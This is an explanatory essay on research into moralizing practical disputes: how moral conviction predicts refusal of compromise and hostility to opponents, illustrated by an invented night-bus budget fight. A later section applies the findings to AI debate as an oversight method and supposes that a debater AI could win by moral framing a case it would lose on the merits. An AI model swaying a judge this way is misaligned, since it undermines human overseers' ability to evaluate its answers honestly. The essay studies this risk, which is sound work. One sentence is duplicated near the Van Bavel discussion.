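# Moralizing a practical dispute: how it blocks compromise and how it could sway the judges of AI debates

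## What does it mean to moralize a practical dispute?

To moralize a practical dispute is to recast it as a matter of right and wrong. The parties to such a dispute would ordinarily settle it by comparing what each option costs, what it achieves and whether anyone can carry it out. Psychologists and political scientists have studied for about two decades what changes when people come to see such an issue in moral terms, mostly by surveying citizens about politics. Their findings also bear on a proposal in AI safety to have two AI systems argue before a judge, because a debater might win by moralizing a question that it would lose on the practical merits.

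An invented city runs its buses all night on every line. The council has a fixed sum for night service, and the lines to the outer districts carry few passengers. The council can keep every line as it is, close the little-used lines and run the others more often, or do some of both. For example, it could run the outer lines only on nights when the hospital and the warehouses change shifts, and move the spare buses to the centre on other nights.

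A councillor who wants to keep every line might argue that the outer lines have few riders, but most of them own no car, and employers there would struggle to fill night shifts without the buses. The councillor might add that reopening a closed line is expensive, and that more buses in the centre would spare people a short wait, which matters less than a job. This is a practical frame because the councillor defends the position in terms of cost, efficiency or feasibility.

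The same councillor could argue for the same outcome in a moral frame, which appeals to harm, fairness, rights or wrongdoing. The councillor could say that the people on those buses clean the hospital wards and stock the shelves while everyone else sleeps, that leaving them at a dark roadside so people coming home from restaurants can wait a little less would be abandoning them, and that a decent city does not abandon people to save money.

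The facts are nearly the same in both speeches, but the middle option and the opponent are seen differently. In the practical version, the middle option is a compromise that gives each side part of what it wants, and the council can haggle over how many nights. In the moral version, it still leaves people at the roadside on some nights, and whoever votes for it shares in the wrong. The opponent was a colleague who had misjudged the ridership figures and might be persuaded by better ones, but is now someone willing to strand cleaners for the convenience of diners.

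The other side can also moralize, by saying that sending near-empty buses around the suburbs while crowds stand in the cold is unfair to the crowds, who also pay for the buses. Nothing so far shows that either moral argument is mistaken. Perhaps closing the lines really would wrong the people who depend on them.

Moral conviction is a person's belief that their attitude on an issue reflects their core sense of right and wrong. An attitude gains moral conviction through moralization and loses it through de-moralization. A frame is a feature of a message, so moral framing and moral conviction can occur separately. For example, a councillor can give the moral speech without believing it, and a listener can feel moral conviction about the buses after hearing only ridership figures.

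### Preference, convention, moral imperative

The most developed account of what sets moral attitudes apart is the domain theory of attitudes, which the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues set out in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson et al., 2021). The theory sorts attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives, according to how people experience them. Preferences are matters of taste, and people mostly tolerate tastes they don't share. Conventions rest on a group's practices or an authority's rules, and people apply them only within the group. For example, Americans think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but don't object to it in Britain. People experience a moral imperative as a fact about the world that applies to everyone, regardless of the law or majority opinion. According to the theory, moral imperatives also bring stronger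 emotion, a sense of obligation and less tolerance of people who disagree.

Different people can place the same policy in any of the three domains. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, Novak and Skitka (2025) use the example of legal marijuana. One supporter wants it because she enjoys the drug, but she would not end a friendship over the issue. Another supports it because so many states have legalized it that it now seems normal. A third supports it out of moral conviction, and to her it is as plainly right as two and two make four.

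The night buses divide people in the same way. Three residents would sign the same petition for the outer line, one because it stops near her door, another because the city has always run it, and the third because he thinks it wrong to strand people at night.

The councillor's practical argument does not fit this scheme well. The claim that more frequent buses would carry more people is a forecast, not a taste or a custom, and ridership counts could prove it false. Studies of moral conviction mostly treat such a position simply as low in moral conviction. That works well enough, but it means that the "nonmoral" condition of an experiment is sometimes narrower than a comparison of costs and benefits for a whole city.

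### Asking people whether their view is moral

Skitka and her collaborators measure moral conviction by asking people about it. They typically name an issue and ask how much the respondent's feelings about it are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong", with five possible answers from "not at all" to "very much". *Moral and religious convictions*, a 2018 study by Skitka and three co-authors, used between one and four such items. When it used several, the answers were reasonably consistent with one another, with reliability coefficients between .71 and .90 (1 would mean perfect consistency).

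The method assumes that people can tell whether a view they hold is a moral one. Skitka and colleagues defend this assumption with research on how people distinguish moral rules from conventions, which children can do at little more than three years old. They also treat moral conviction as a matter of degree, because its strength predicts things that the label "moral" alone does not, such as how much distance people keep from those who disagree.

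This method may be circular, because the scale asks people whether their view is moral and the researchers then report that moral views behave as moral views should. People who call a view moral on a questionnaire may only mean that they feel strongly about it.

Skitka and colleagues deliberately leave out items about whether the view is objectively true, whether it holds for everyone, or how important it is. They also excluded from their review studies that used importance as a stand-in for moral conviction, and they object to scales that include universality. Researchers can't use such a scale to find out whether moral convictions feel universal, because universality is already part of what it measures.

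Measuring moral conviction separately from perceived objectivity and universality makes it possible to test whether they are connected. G. Scott Morgan and Skitka did this in a 2020 conference paper, which is summarized in the review they co-wrote. They asked people about abortion, capital punishment, gun control, immigration and other issues. For each issue, they measured how much moral conviction people had, how far people thought their own position was objectively true, and how far they thought it applied universally. Across 21 issues in three studies, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with perceived objectivity and at 0.44 with perceived universality. Moral conviction still predicted both after controlling for attitude strength, which covers the other ways an opinion can be strong, such as how extreme or important it is, or how much it touches the person's own life.

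A correlation of 0.50 is substantial for this kind of research, but it means that the two measures share only a quarter of their variance. Many people must hold a view with moral conviction without calling it a fact. Moss (2025) points to studies in which people judged some moral issues to be objective and others relative. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review of this literature, lists two other correlates of perceived objectivity: how strongly people agree with a moral statement and how widely they believe their society accepts it. Controlling for attitude strength should account for strength of agreement, but it may not account for perceived consensus, so some of the 0.50 may reflect a sense that "everyone knows this".

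### Is it just a strong opinion?

If "moral" only meant "strong", answers to the moral items should rise and fall with the ordinary measures of strength. To test this, the political scientist Timothy Ryan, in *No Compromise* (2014), asked 217 students and 472 Americans recruited online about five issues: collective bargaining, Social Security reform, same-sex marriage, stem cell research and the troops in Afghanistan. For each issue, he measured the moral conviction behind the person's opinion, along with how extreme, important and personally relevant the opinion was.

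Moral conviction correlated only moderately with the other three measures, mostly below 0.4 and rarely above 0.5. Ryan also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together. The moral questions formed their own group, always loading above 0.77 on their shared factor, while no measure of strength loaded above 0.37 on it.

Moral conviction also differed from the other measures in what it predicted. Ryan put all four measures into the same regression to predict how people felt about those who disagreed with them. Moral conviction had the largest coefficient for anger and disgust on nearly every issue, but its relationship with fear was perhaps a third as strong. If the moral items were simply measuring intensity, it is hard to see why they would predict anger and disgust more strongly than fear.

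Respondents do not seem to have read "moral" as "religious". In a national survey that Ryan also analysed, church attendance explained less than 3% of the variation in people's general tendency to moralize issues. Controlling for attendance did not weaken the link between that tendency and a one-sided view of the parties and candidates.

Not everyone separates moral conviction from attitude strength. Luttrell and Togans (2021) count the moral basis of an attitude as a predictor of its strength, and Ryan himself speaks of a dimension of strength. The disagreement is mostly about labels. Under either view, researchers can measure the moral component separately, and it differs between people who are thinking about the same issue.

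All of that evidence relies on people describing their own attitudes. In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) instead told participants when to judge an action morally. In the first of three experiments, 45 undergraduates rated actions ranging from murder to riding a bike, sometimes as morally good or bad and sometimes as pragmatically good or bad. After each rating, they said how many other people should do the same thing. Across the three experiments, participants rated the same actions faster and more extremely when they judged them morally. Their moral ratings were also more closely linked than their pragmatic ratings to the belief that everybody, or nobody, should act that way. Participants could switch between the two ways of judging from one trial to the next.

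For the night buses, I would give this more weight than any of the correlations, because the action stays the same and only the question changes.

For the night buses, this result deserves more weight than any of the correlations because the action stays fixed and only the question changes. But "pragmatically good" in these experiments meant good for the participant personally. A councillor who compares what two timetables would do for the whole city is not asking what suits her, so her judgement might not differ from a moral one in the same ways.

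### No issue is practical in itself

Political scientists have often decided in advance which issues are moral, including abortion and the death penalty but not budgets and taxes. As Ryan recounts, they disagree about the environment and welfare, but they agree that economic issues are not moral. Campaigners make moral arguments about economic issues too. In 2011 the progressive Christian group Sojourners joined the federal budget fight with the slogan "What would Jesus cut?", and the president of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, praised a Republican plan by calling budgets "moral documents".

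Ryan tested the assumption on a February 2012 survey of 1,314 respondents, weighted to represent the American public. Each respondent picked the most and least important of ten issues, then rated how much their opinions on those two issues, and on a third chosen at random, were a matter of moral conviction. Ryan ranked the issues by the ratings for the randomly chosen ones. The budget deficit came last, as the old lists would predict. But education came first, health care ranked above abortion, and education and the deficit were only 0.17 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings varied more within issues than between them. On many issues, a sizeable group gave the highest possible rating while another gave the lowest.

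The order of the issues is only approximate. It rests on a single question, and the random draw guaranteed only 82 answers per issue, so issues next to each other on the list could easily switch places in another sample. The variation among people on the same issue is better supported, because it also appeared in Ryan's student and online samples. Even on collective bargaining law, some people in those samples reported strong moral conviction while others said they had none.

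Whether people see an issue as moral can also change over time. Americans once treated smoking as a matter of taste and have moralized it over the past half-century or so. According to the account that Skitka and colleagues cite, the first American restrictions on abortion came from concerns about medical licensing and doctors' wish to hold off competition from midwives and homeopaths.

The night-bus question is therefore practical only as long as the people arguing about it treat it that way, and some of them may never have done so. If collective bargaining law can stir moral conviction, bus lines probably can too.

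### Debates between AI systems

The evidence so far is about the opinions people hold, and many of those people were American students and survey respondents. Judging a debate between AIs is a different activity, so applying the findings to it requires an inference.

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems with more knowledge than the people overseeing them. A person cannot reliably grade an answer she could not have worked out or checked herself, so training a system on her grades may produce answers that only sound right. If the two debaters are about equally capable and only one can win, each has a reason to point out the flaws in the other's case, so the judge does not have to find them unaided.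 She can follow the dispute down to something small enough to check, such as one line of a proof or one sentence in a document. The hope is that a debater will find it harder to defend a falsehood than to expose one.

Researchers can test that hope on questions with known answers. For instance, they can give the debaters a text that the judge has not seen, ask a question about it, and count how often the judge gets it right.

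The dispute over the night buses has no answer key. A judge can check some parts of it, such as how many people ride the last bus to the outer districts, and if one debater inflates that number, the other can produce the count. But the debaters might agree on every number, and one of them might then argue that closing the line would abandon the people who use it. The other can reply that "abandon" is the wrong word, or that people waiting in the centre also have claims. The judge can't check these replies like lines of a proof and has to decide how much weight to give each one.

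A pragmatic judge, meaning one who compares the expected consequences of the options, would weigh what would happen to those passengers along with everything else. A judge who had come to see the matter as one of right and wrong might not weigh the consequences at all. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, describe moral convictions as resistant to cost-benefit analysis. They are writing about beliefs that people already hold strongly, so it is less certain that a few minutes of moral argument could have the same effect on someone judging a debate, and less certain still that it could affect an AI judge this way. But on a question like this, two judges could read the same transcript, accept the same facts and still name different winners because they applied different standards, and no one could settle which of them was right by looking up the answer.

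## Do people who moralize an issue refuse compromise, even at a cost to themselves?

A person who cares only about results will accept half of what she wants when the alternative is nothing. If moral conviction stops people from weighing results, we would expect some of them to refuse that half. Ryan tested this in four studies of American citizens, reported in a chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *No Compromise*. He published a version with three studies in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2017, but all coefficients from his work below come from the 2014 chapter. The published article seems to show the same main pattern. According to *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, a Pacific Standard press report on the article, the extremity of a person's position and its moral basis best predict unwillingness to compromise.

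### Compromise in the abstract

The first study reused the February 2012 national survey of 1,314 people. Ryan averaged each respondent's three ratings of moral conviction to estimate how readily that person moralizes politics in general. Respondents also said whether they would prefer a president who "compromises to get things done" or one who sticks to principles no matter what, and later answered the same question about a member of Congress.

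People who moralized more were less likely to choose the compromiser. In a probit model, a regression for either-or answers, the coefficient for moralizing was -0.350 for the president (p < .06) and -0.429 for the member of Congress (p < .03). The model controlled for party attachment, ideology, political knowledge, religion, age and other factors. Conservatism had a much larger coefficient (-0.782 and -0.709), probably because Republicans in Congress were firmly resisting Democratic proposals at the time.

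This is the weakest of the four studies. One of the two results misses the usual 5% significance threshold, and the question offers "principles" as the alternative to compromise, a word that may simply appeal to people who see many issues as matters of right and wrong. Americans also answer differently when asked about compromise on a particular issue. In a 2007 Pew Research Center poll that Ryan cites, 75% said they admired politicians who were willing to compromise. When Pew asked about compromise on the environment, illegal immigration, federal taxes and abortion, support ranged from 25% to 54%.

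### Particular deals and the politicians who make them

The second study therefore asked about specific deals. After rating their opinions on five issues, the 217 students and 472 online respondents saw, without warning, a compromise on each one. For Social Security, the American public pension scheme, they had first chosen between raising taxes and cutting future benefits. The compromise would end some tax deductions, so that most people would pay more, and reduce benefits for anyone more than five years from retirement. Respondents rated each compromise on a seven-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose".

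Ryan pooled the answers from each sample in a regression of this form, with every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

approval of the compromise = b₁ × extremity + b₂ × importance + b₃ × personal relevance + b₄ × moral conviction + a constant for each issue + a constant for each person

The constant for each issue accounts for some compromises being more popular than others. The constant for each person accounts for anything about a respondent that stays the same across issues, such as party or temperament. The analysis therefore tests whether the same student likes a compromise less on the issues he moralizes more.

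Stronger moral conviction goes with a lower score, though the difference is modest. The coefficient on moral conviction was -0.145 among students and -0.123 online, so moving from the lowest to the highest conviction corresponds to a drop of a little under one step on the seven-point scale. The drop for extremity was slightly larger, at a little over one step (-0.187 and -0.198).

Several weeks later, some of the participants took part in a separate laboratory study that asked again about compromise on some of the same issues. Their earlier moral conviction still predicted opposition (p < .02), while none of the other measures did (all p > .48). The delay matters because people who have just called a view moral may feel they ought to reject a compromise on it to be consistent, but they are unlikely to keep up a casual answer for several weeks.

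The third study concerned politicians rather than deals. In May and June 2013, a national sample of 1,345 people gave their views on cutting Social Security benefits and then read about two candidates for Congress who agreed with them. Those who favoured cuts, for example, read about two fairly conservative Republicans. Both candidates supported lower monthly payments and a higher retirement age, and rejected higher taxes on the middle class. They differed only on higher business taxes, which one rejected and the other called negotiable. Ryan subtracted each respondent's support for the uncompromising candidate from their support for the one willing to negotiate.

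Among the 1,052 people who saw liberal candidates, the coefficient on moral conviction was -0.108, and controlling for income, or for strength of partisanship and church attendance, barely changed it. So people with more moral conviction gave lower ratings to a politician on their own side for being open to talks on one point out of four. The result is less clear among the 293 people who saw conservative candidates, where the coefficient was -0.073 and could be due to chance.

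The table shows the coefficients from the second and third studies. A negative number means less support for the compromise or for the candidate willing to negotiate.

| | Five compromises, students | Five compromises, online | Two candidates, national sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity | -0.187 | -0.198 | -0.130 |
| Importance | -0.170 | -0.059 | -0.032 |
| Personal relevance | -0.004 | 0.009 | -0.024 |
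| Moral conviction | -0.145 | -0.123 | -0.108 |

Personal relevance, such as having one's own pension at stake, made no detectable difference to people's willingness to compromise in any of the results. Importance had a clear effect only among the students. Extremity had the largest coefficient in every column, so the most useful single question for predicting who will reject a deal is how strongly the person favours one side.

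That does not make moral conviction redundant, because each coefficient shows what a measure adds after controlling for the other three. The comparison may even slightly understate the effect of moral conviction. If seeing an issue as a matter of right and wrong pushes people towards the ends of the scale, the model counts part of that effect as an effect of extremity.

### Refusing money so that an opponent gets none

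People give up nothing when they reject a compromise on a questionnaire. In the fourth study, Ryan offered the same national sample a payment, on condition that a political group on the other side of the Social Security question also received a donation. For people who opposed cuts, the group was the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative organisation. For people who favoured cuts, it was the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, whose supporters strongly oppose changes to benefits. People with no preference saw one of the two versions at random. Everyone chose from the same five options.

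| Respondent receives | Group receives | Chose this, Tea Party version | Chose this, Progressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $5.00 | 21.0% | 32.2% |
| $3.00 | $3.50 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| $1.00 | $0.50 | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 65.4% | 44.0% |

A respondent who cared only about money would take four dollars. One who would accept money only if she gained more than the group would stop at one dollar, and one who would also accept an equal gain would stop at two. Few people chose an amount between nothing and the full four dollars, and refusing everything was the most common choice in both versions.

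Ryan asked people what they would accept rather than what they would pay, for two reasons. Anybody can turn down a sum, but what people can pay depends on how much money they have. Taking the money also looks like complicity when the starting point is that nobody gets anything.

The refusal rates include people with little moral conviction, so they cannot show what moral conviction does. To estimate that, he used an ordered probit model, which treats the five options as ranked. On its own, moral conviction had a coefficient of -0.718, meaning that people with more of it accepted less. His main model added extremity, importance and relevance, which cut the coefficient by about half, to -0.342. With a p-value of .08, that result is only marginally significant, passing the 10% threshold but not the usual 5%. Adding income to the main model gave a p-value of .07, and adding partisanship and church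 attendance instead gave .05. The coefficient on extremity was -0.525 in the main model and easily significant.

Moral conviction more clearly predicted refusing everything in a different model, which compares each option separately with taking the full four dollars. That result was significant at the 5% level. But this model was a supplementary check, and the main model is the better single summary of the payment task. It indicates that people with more moral conviction probably gave up more money, and that extremity explains the refusals better.

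Refusing also may not show indifference to costs and benefits. Someone who believes that the Tea Party Patriots do real harm can keep five dollars from them by giving up four. That is a fair price if she would otherwise spend her own money opposing them, so she may have weighed the costs and benefits before refusing. The task also offers no middle policy, so it tests whether people accept a deal that benefits both sides, but not whether they would give up some of their programme if the other side did the same.

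*The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions* cites a case outside political bargaining, in which people with strong moral convictions about Wal-Mart's business practices acted less in their own interest and paid more for consumer goods.

### Bargaining with an opponent

Nobody in those four studies had to reach agreement with another person. *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (2020), by Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, reports three experiments in which people had to do so, with real payments. They also explained the game used in the experiments to general readers in *The shutdown took so long to end*, an article in The Conversation prompted by the deadlock over a border wall that had partly closed the American government.

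Each participant played a legislator. The researchers paired people who disagreed, for example matching someone who wanted a higher minimum wage with someone who wanted a lower one. The two bargained over a series of political issues. They could earn money on an issue only if they reached a deal on it, and each earned more the more the other conceded.

On road tolls, an issue with little moral significance for most people, 72% of pairs reached a deal, compared with 60% on funding for stem cell research. Pairs that didn't reach a deal left with nothing.

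Greed can also prevent a deal in this game, because a player earns more by holding out for concessions. That would explain why so many pairs failed to agree on road tolls, but not the gap between the two issues, since the same incentive applied to stem cells. However, the issues differ in other ways. For example, people's opinions about stem cell research may be more extreme as well as more moral.

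Delton and colleagues therefore also looked at the participants' own attitudes. Across the three experiments, extremity and moral conviction each independently and consistently predicted tough bargaining. Personal relevance did not affect it, and importance had inconsistent effects. This is nearly the same pattern as in the dissertation, and it comes from a task in which stubbornness could cost both players their pay. Delton and colleagues were less surprised by the result for extremity, which they describe as a general index of attitude strength.

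They also found that liberals and conservatives differed substantially in how much moral conviction they felt about particular issues. So on some issues, one negotiator may be bargaining while the other thinks she is being asked to do something wrong. The first might keep improving the offer without understanding why the other refuses it.

Even so, three in five pairs reached a deal on stem cell research. The researchers suspect that moral outrage is a bigger obstacle to compromise in real politics, where both sides work hard to look righteous and politicians fear their voters. They may well be right, but a game about fictional policies cannot confirm it.

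### Is it the issue or the person?

Some people may be absolutist about everything. They would call most of their opinions moral and also reject most compromises, so the two would be correlated even if moral conviction about a given issue did not make people less willing to compromise on it.

There is evidence that such people exist. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* treats absolutism as a psychological predisposition that varies between people, and tests this with several observational analyses and an experiment. Absolutists were more likely to adopt extreme opinions, to be intolerant of political disagreement and to punish politicians who compromise. Ryan found almost exactly this last result in his study of two candidates.

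Absolutism could also explain much of his other evidence. The first study measured a general tendency to moralize, which may be nearly the same trait. The candidate and payment studies asked each person about a single issue, so they cannot separate a moralized view of Social Security from a habit of moralizing. Controlling for partisanship and church attendance does not control for absolutism, because a person can be absolutist without being partisan or devout.

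The study of five compromises is much harder to explain this way, because it compares each person's answers across issues. A trait that a person brings equally to all five cancels out. The students and online respondents were less willing to compromise on the issues they moralized more. Ryan expected both differences between people and differences between issues for the same person to matter. He likened moral conviction to physical fitness, since some people are fitter than others overall, and the same person can have stronger arms than legs.

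Comparing people with themselves still does not show that moral conviction causes them to refuse compromise, because these studies did not assign moral conviction at random. A student who has already decided not to compromise on same-sex marriage may describe his view as moral because of that decision, or something else about the issue, such as what his friends say about it, may produce both. The summary of the 2017 article says that moralized attitudes "lead citizens to oppose compromises", a stronger claim than these designs can support. Testing the causal claim requires changing how people see an issue. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* tries to do this with experiments that assign moral arguments at random.

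All four of Ryan's studies also used American samples, which he collected in 2012 and 2013. Novak and Skitka included Indian participants in their 2025 work, but they studied how moral conviction relates to identity, not whether it makes people refuse deals.

### Following a rule instead of weighing a gain

Ryan explains his results by a shift in how people decide. He suggests that on issues they see as matters of right and wrong, ordinary people use what philosophers call deontological reasoning, whether or not they have heard of the theory. They ask whether a rule forbids or requires an action, and a larger gain does not make a forbidden action acceptable. This makes compromise harder, because most compromises depend on letting a gain in one place offset a loss in another.

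Putting numbers on the night bus example shows how this would block a compromise. A resident wants the outer line to run seven nights a week, and each night is worth one point to her. The council offers three nights, which are worth three points. If she refuses, she thinks there is a one in four chance of getting all seven nights and otherwise she gets none, which is worth 1.75 points on average, so she should accept the offer.

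Now suppose she believes it is wrong to vote for any plan that strands people, and that voting for one would take away two points. Accepting is now worth one point and refusing is still worth 1.75, so she refuses, even though she expects fewer buses as a result. If the council closes the line against her vote, people are stranded every night, but she has not broken her rule. She would still accept an offer of four nights, which would be worth two points. If she would not break the rule for any number of points, she would accept only an offer of all seven nights.

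Experiments on moral dilemmas show people refusing compromise. In one that Ryan describes, researchers asked people whether they would open a dam to save twenty species of fish if doing so would wipe out two others. Many refused, letting the twenty die out because they did not want to cause the death of any species. In another, researchers asked Israelis and Palestinians about hypothetical peace settlements. Adding money to an otherwise identical settlement increased support for political violence. If people were only following a rule that money cannot outweigh, the money should have made no difference, so the increase suggests that they took the offer of payment as a further insult.

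*A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) offers one theory of why people judge actions in this way even when the results can be much worse. It proposes that moral condemnation helps bystanders to a quarrel choose the same side as one another. They could all back the person of higher status, which would avoid a damaging fight, but then powerful people could exploit everyone else. Siding against whoever broke a rule avoids both problems. *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) argues that this would explain why people judge what someone did more than what that person meant to bring about. The theory is still a conjecture about evolution, and the findings on compromise do not depend on it.

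The next chapter of the dissertation tests the rule-following explanation more directly, with citizens' responses to political arguments. Ryan reports that people with more moral conviction rejected arguments about a policy's costs and benefits, and kept their opinions when they learned of effects that counted against those opinions. Responding to arguments is closer to a debate judge's task than turning down a payment is, although these citizens already had a view on the policies.

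Few people seem to follow such rules regardless of the consequences. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment in which people judged 21 versions of a dilemma that set a moral duty against a better overall outcome. Fifteen versions allowed an intermediate solution, and 71% of participants chose one at least once. Of those who compromised, 85% did so at least three times, so these were not slips. Ryan similarly says that people in this frame of mind give costs and benefits much less weight but do not ignore them. His payment task cannot measure how much less, because a person who turned down four dollars might have accepted four hundred.

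He also thinks that the mind first marks something as forbidden or required, and that the person experiences this mark as a sense that the issue is a matter of right and wrong. If so, getting someone to describe an issue in moral terms would not be enough to make her refuse a compromise. She would also have to adopt a rule that the compromise breaks, such as "A decent city does not abandon people." Agreeing that "this is a moral question" would not give her such a rule. A person can also believe, with complete moral conviction, that the right thing is whatever helps the most people, and for her, three nights of buses might be exactly what morality requires.

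## How does moral conviction change the way people treat opponents and fair procedures?

People with strong moral convictions tend to judge their opponents more harshly, and some evidence suggests that they care less about whether a decision came from a fair procedure. Both attitudes matter after an offer is rejected. A resident who turns down three nights of buses still has to deal with the councillors who offered them and, if nobody agrees, live with the result of the council's vote.

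### From a mistaken view to a bad character

Ryan begins his dissertation by asking why political disagreements often make people enemies when a disagreement about Brussels sprouts need not. In one of his examples from the 2012 presidential campaign, a man refused to feed a dinner guest after learning that the guest planned to vote for Obama.

Bauman and Helzer (2023), in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, trace this hostility to people's sense that their moral convictions are facts that bind everyone, whatever the authorities say. An opponent can't excuse himself by saying that customs differ where he grew up or that he was only following the rules, so people with the conviction hold him responsible for being wrong.

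Someone who sees a dispute as moral may blame an opponent's error on his character. Psychologists call a situation "strong" when everyone in it knows how they are supposed to behave. Stopping at a red light reveals little about a driver, but running it makes him seem reckless. If moral questions feel like strong situations, giving the wrong answer will also seem to reveal a flaw in character.

The inference is poor, because the councillors can agree that ridership is a matter of fact and still think a colleague made an honest mistake in counting it. To blame someone for a moral mistake, they must also assume that any decent person would have seen the right answer, which is hard to believe when people who seem decent disagree.

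Skitka and colleagues cite a study in which people with stronger convictions felt more negative emotion towards political opponents, largely because they saw supporting their own side as a moral obligation. To them, an opponent has failed in a duty as well as being wrong.

A low opinion of someone's character then affects the whole impression of them. In the research that Bauman and Helzer review, information about whether a person means well counts up to twice as much as information about how capable they are. Anger makes the impression harder to correct, because angry people feel more certain and may not take in information that would change their minds. They are also more likely to assume that someone has been harmed.

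People may even judge character by whether someone weighs consequences. Bauman and Helzer describe a study by Uhlmann and colleagues (2013) that used dilemmas such as a lifeboat that will sink unless someone throws a dying man overboard. Participants thought a person who threw him overboard had less empathy and integrity than one who refused, even though on average they considered throwing him overboard the more moral choice. A councillor who counts passengers might likewise lose the trust of residents who think her count is correct. But cancelling a bus is much less shocking than drowning a man, so the effect could be far smaller or absent.

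### Distance, anger and hostility

Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) measured how far people sit from an opponent. Students came to the laboratory expecting to meet another student for a study of how people get to know each other. The experimenter told them that this student strongly supported abortion rights, then took them to a room where a bag and a jacket lay on one chair and more chairs were stacked against the wall. He acted surprised that the other student was missing, asked the participant to take a chair from the stack and sit down, and left to look for the student. When he returned, he measured the distance between the two chairs.

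Participants with more moral conviction sat closer to the other student's chair if they supported abortion rights and further away if they opposed them. The effect remained after controlling for attitude strength, which the researchers had measured in class at the start of the semester. Wright, Cullum and Schwab (2008) replicated the result and found similar effects with a student who opposed abortion and with other issues.

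Few participants could have guessed that the position of their chair mattered, so this is better evidence than a questionnaire. But sitting farther away is a mild form of intolerance, and someone who expects an awkward conversation may do it without thinking any worse of the other person.

In surveys, people with more moral conviction about issues such as capital punishment or nuclear power say they would be less comfortable with someone who disagrees, whether as a friend, romantic partner, doctor or shopkeeper. Practical worries about getting along can't easily explain the answer about shopkeepers, because a shopkeeper's opinion of nuclear power doesn't affect the groceries he sells. Skitka and colleagues report that the link between moral conviction and distance from opponents holds in China as well as in the United States, and that children and adolescents are also less accepting of disagreement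 on issues they classify as moral.

The anger and disgust that accompany moral conviction suggest that people feel some hostility toward their opponents, beyond wanting to keep away from them. Ryan found this anger on economic issues as well as on those usually called moral, so a dispute over a transport budget could provoke it too.

*The Moral Roots of Partisan Division* (Garrett and Bankert, 2018) found in two national samples that people who tend to moralize politics favoured their own party more, kept more distance from the other party's supporters and were more hostile to them. This was true regardless of how strongly they identified with their party. Still, absolutism could explain some of this hostility, as it could some of Ryan's results on compromise.

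### Which disagreements cost trust?

People tend to like each other less when they disagree about anything that matters to them, so Jung and Clifford (2024), in *Varieties of Values*, tested whether disagreement over moral values reduces liking more than disagreement over other values. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 863 Americans about 21 values that psychologists and political scientists study, including care, fairness, tradition, limited government, achievement and pleasure.

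Each respondent saw six statements expressing different values, such as "It is important to me to never act unfairly", and rated their agreement with each one and their moral conviction about it. They then read descriptions of six invented people. Each description included the person's age, job, religion, party, hobby and a few other details, along with whether the person agreed with one of the six statements, which the researchers decided at random. Respondents rated how they felt about each person, how happy they would be to have that person as a neighbour, and how comfortable they would be leaving that person to look after their house.

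Disagreement lowered these ratings by an average of 0.11 across all the values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Belonging to the opposing party instead of the respondent's own lowered them by 0.09. The effect of disagreement was much larger for values that the respondent moralized, as the table shows.

| Effect of disagreement on | Lowest moral conviction | Highest moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling towards the person | -0.09 | -0.16 |
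| Having the person as a neighbour | -0.05 | -0.15 |
| Leaving the person to look after the house | -0.03 | -0.13 |

People like someone less for rejecting even a value that they don't moralize, but they would trust that person to house-sit almost as readily. They are more hesitant when the person rejects a value they do moralize, though the drop of 0.13 is modest, about half a step on the five-point scale they used to rate a house-sitter.

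Some values provoke this reaction more than others. Care scored highest on moral conviction among the people who endorsed it, at 4.25 out of 5, and power scored lowest, at 2.92. Across the 21 values, average moral conviction correlated at -0.82 with the effect of disagreement, so the more people moralized a value, the more negatively they reacted to a stranger who rejected it. Disagreement had the largest effect for benevolence, universalism, care and fairness, while hedonism, achievement and stimulation were among the values with the smallest effects.

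Jung and Clifford think cooperation explains the pattern. A neighbour who doesn't care about achievement harms nobody, but one who sees nothing wrong with cheating may be a threat. If that is right, some of the distrust is reasonable, because a person would be foolish to leave her keys with someone who has just said that fairness doesn't matter.

Jung and Clifford assigned disagreement at random, so it very probably caused the lower ratings, but they did not randomly assign moral conviction. Their main models also don't control for how important each value was to the respondent, so importance may account for part of the apparent effect of moral conviction. Absolutism is a less likely explanation, because the result held when they compared ratings made by the same respondent.

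The night-bus dispute need not involve any disagreement of this kind. Both councillors would presumably say they care about people who need help. But a speech about abandoning the cleaners implies that whoever votes to close the line does not care about them. If listeners accept this, they may treat a disagreement about a timetable as one about care, and could lose trust in the opponent as well as goodwill. This is an inference, since the invented people in the experiment openly rejected the values.

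### A null result and a distracted mind

Bizumic and colleagues (2017) found no relationship between moral conviction and prejudice. Skitka and colleagues reply in a footnote that the study did not account for whether participants agreed with the people they were rating. That could matter because, in the chair experiment, moral conviction went with sitting closer among participants who agreed with the other person and further away among those who disagreed. A researcher who combined the two groups might have found no relationship.

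The reply is plausible, but the researchers offered it after the fact, their own findings are at stake, and the footnote includes no reanalysis that would confirm it. It also narrows their claim. If they are right, moral conviction makes people harsher towards those who disagree about the issue in question, and may make them warmer towards those who agree, but it doesn't make them more prejudiced in general.

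The link between conviction and intolerance also depends on how much attention people can spare. Skitka and colleagues describe a study by Baumgartner and Morgan (2019) in which the link was weaker when participants were mindful and stronger when they were under mental load. This suggests that the reaction is more automatic than deliberate.

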